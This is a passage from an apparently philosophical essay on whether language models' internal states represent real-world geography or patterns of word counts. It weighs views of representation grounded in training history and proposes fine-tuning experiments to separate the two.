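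To settle this, Williams looks at how the model came to behave as it does, following an idea of Shea's. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past. Catching them helped its ancestors survive because the things were usually food, so the frog succeeds when it catches food and fails when it catches a drifting speck. Learning from feedback can set a standard of success in the same way, and to find that standard we ask which property of past outcomes strengthened the behavior.

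In the first phase of a language model's training, the feedback depends only on the difference between the predicted token and the actual one. This training does not discourage the model from producing the most likely continuation when it is false, so a model with no further training succeeds by producing likely text. Many developers then train the model on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. Raters mark answers down for being false, so Williams argues that success for such a model can include giving true answers.

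The argument is persuasive for the first phase but less so for the second. Raters can only reward what they believe, so if most of them think that Los Angeles is farther west than Reno, the training favors the false answer in exactly the cases the comparative test needs. Developers also ask raters to judge whether answers are helpful and harmless, which is different from whether they are true. For a clean test, we could train a model on geography questions scored against surveyed coordinates.

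Williams uses the argument to criticize the experiment in which Chen and colleagues edited the coordinates of cities in GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. Neither model was trained on human ratings, yet Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the true country. Williams thinks they should have scored the models by how probable the answer was as text. Chen and colleagues also changed only the match with geography, so we can't compare the effect of that match with the effect of a match with word counts.

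The first objection probably makes little difference to the main numbers. When people write which country a city is in, they are nearly always right, so the two scores would agree about most cities. The objection could matter for the tiny gain from moving cities toward their true coordinates. A fairer score for such models would be their loss on real sentences that mention the edited cities. The lack of a comparison is the more serious problem, because even a large gain could have come from a structure that the model learned from word counts and used to predict words.

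### Who sets the task?

Harding avoids searching through training history. According to Williams, she is willing to let the investigator stipulate the task. If we want to know whether a model's internal coordinates help it name the right country, we make naming the right country the task and measure whether the coordinates help. This is enough for many practical purposes. An engineer who relies on a model's answers about places needs to know what makes them true, regardless of what training rewarded.

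A drawback is that the verdict depends on the investigator. The same state in the same model could count as representing geography in a study that scores outputs by whether they are true, and as representing word patterns in a study that scores them by how likely the text is. Millière and Buckner explain that many philosophers want the standard of correctness to have a further basis, such as a history of selection, because without one we can't distinguish a mistaken representation from a state that merely causes a particular output.

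In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) agree with Williams that training matters but ask a different question. They separate five senses in which a system's states can be called grounded, and argue that the central one is reference, the connection between a state and the thing it is about. In Millière and Buckner's summary of the view, a state needs a causal and informational link to the thing, and a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The training text provides an indirect link to Reno, for example, because people who know about Reno wrote it. Training on human ratings can provide the function, because it favors states that contribute to accurate answers. On this view, a camera or robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

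These conditions don't involve geometry, so a lookup table with a separate label for each city could in principle meet them. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model could refer to Reno without having a map that includes it. A comparative test that favored word counts would then show only that the usefulness of the arrangement of the model's states doesn't come from geography. The states could still refer to places.

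In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a language model represents as a whole, rather than what its internal states represent. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a tourist uses it in Brussels, because norms of proper use determine what it represents. By that standard, Ruyant argues, a language model represents a class of "appropriate" text, which its makers construct by removing duplicates, filtering out passages with blacklisted words, and keeping text that resembles trusted sources such as Wikipedia.

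This view concerns the model as a tool for its users, so it doesn't conflict with a finding that some layer uses a map. But the filtering matters for Williams's test, because "likely text" for a pretrained model means likely in the text its makers selected, and selecting text that resembles an encyclopedia should remove some popular mistakes. The experimenter should therefore count words in the model's own training data, or something close to it, rather than in the language as a whole.

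### A true map as a means to likely text

Even if success for a pretrained model means producing likely text, the model might do this by using the structure of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model has to predict the words of physics textbooks, and some grasp of physics would help. Training to predict words could thus select for states that track the world. Williams accepts this possibility. A model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer to imitate a writer who knows little geography. We can therefore use the training history to decide how to score the comparative test, but not to predict which structure will score higher.

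A map would be most useful for predicting sentences about places that nobody has mentioned together, but good answers about such pairs are compatible with the model using the structure of either the world or the word counts. Two towns that never appear in the same passage can still get sensible positions from the rivers, highways and football teams that each appears with. Similarly, the months still formed a ring after Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months. We therefore still need pairs on which the world and the word counts disagree.

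We could create the disagreement by training a copy of a model a little further on a few hundred news reports that Poland's capital has moved to Kraków. Millions of older sentences would still connect Poland's government with Warsaw, so the overall word counts would barely change. We would then ask questions that the reports don't answer, such as which Polish city new ambassadors move to and how far Poland's capital is from the Slovak border. If the model uses a structure of countries and capitals, its answers should reflect the move. If it uses word associations, Kraków should replace Warsaw mainly in sentences that resemble the reports.

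For the calendar, we could train the model on stories set in a country that has added a thirteenth month between June and July, then ask what month comes six months after March there. The model's answer should change from September to August. Its answers about the ordinary calendar should stay the same, which would show that the training hadn't just made "August" more likely.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because extra training may store new facts separately from the structure the model uses for old ones, as may have happened with Park's invented cities. Before attributing such a result to the lack of a map, we should check where the model stored the new fact, for example by probing whether its internal state for Poland's capital has moved toward Kraków.
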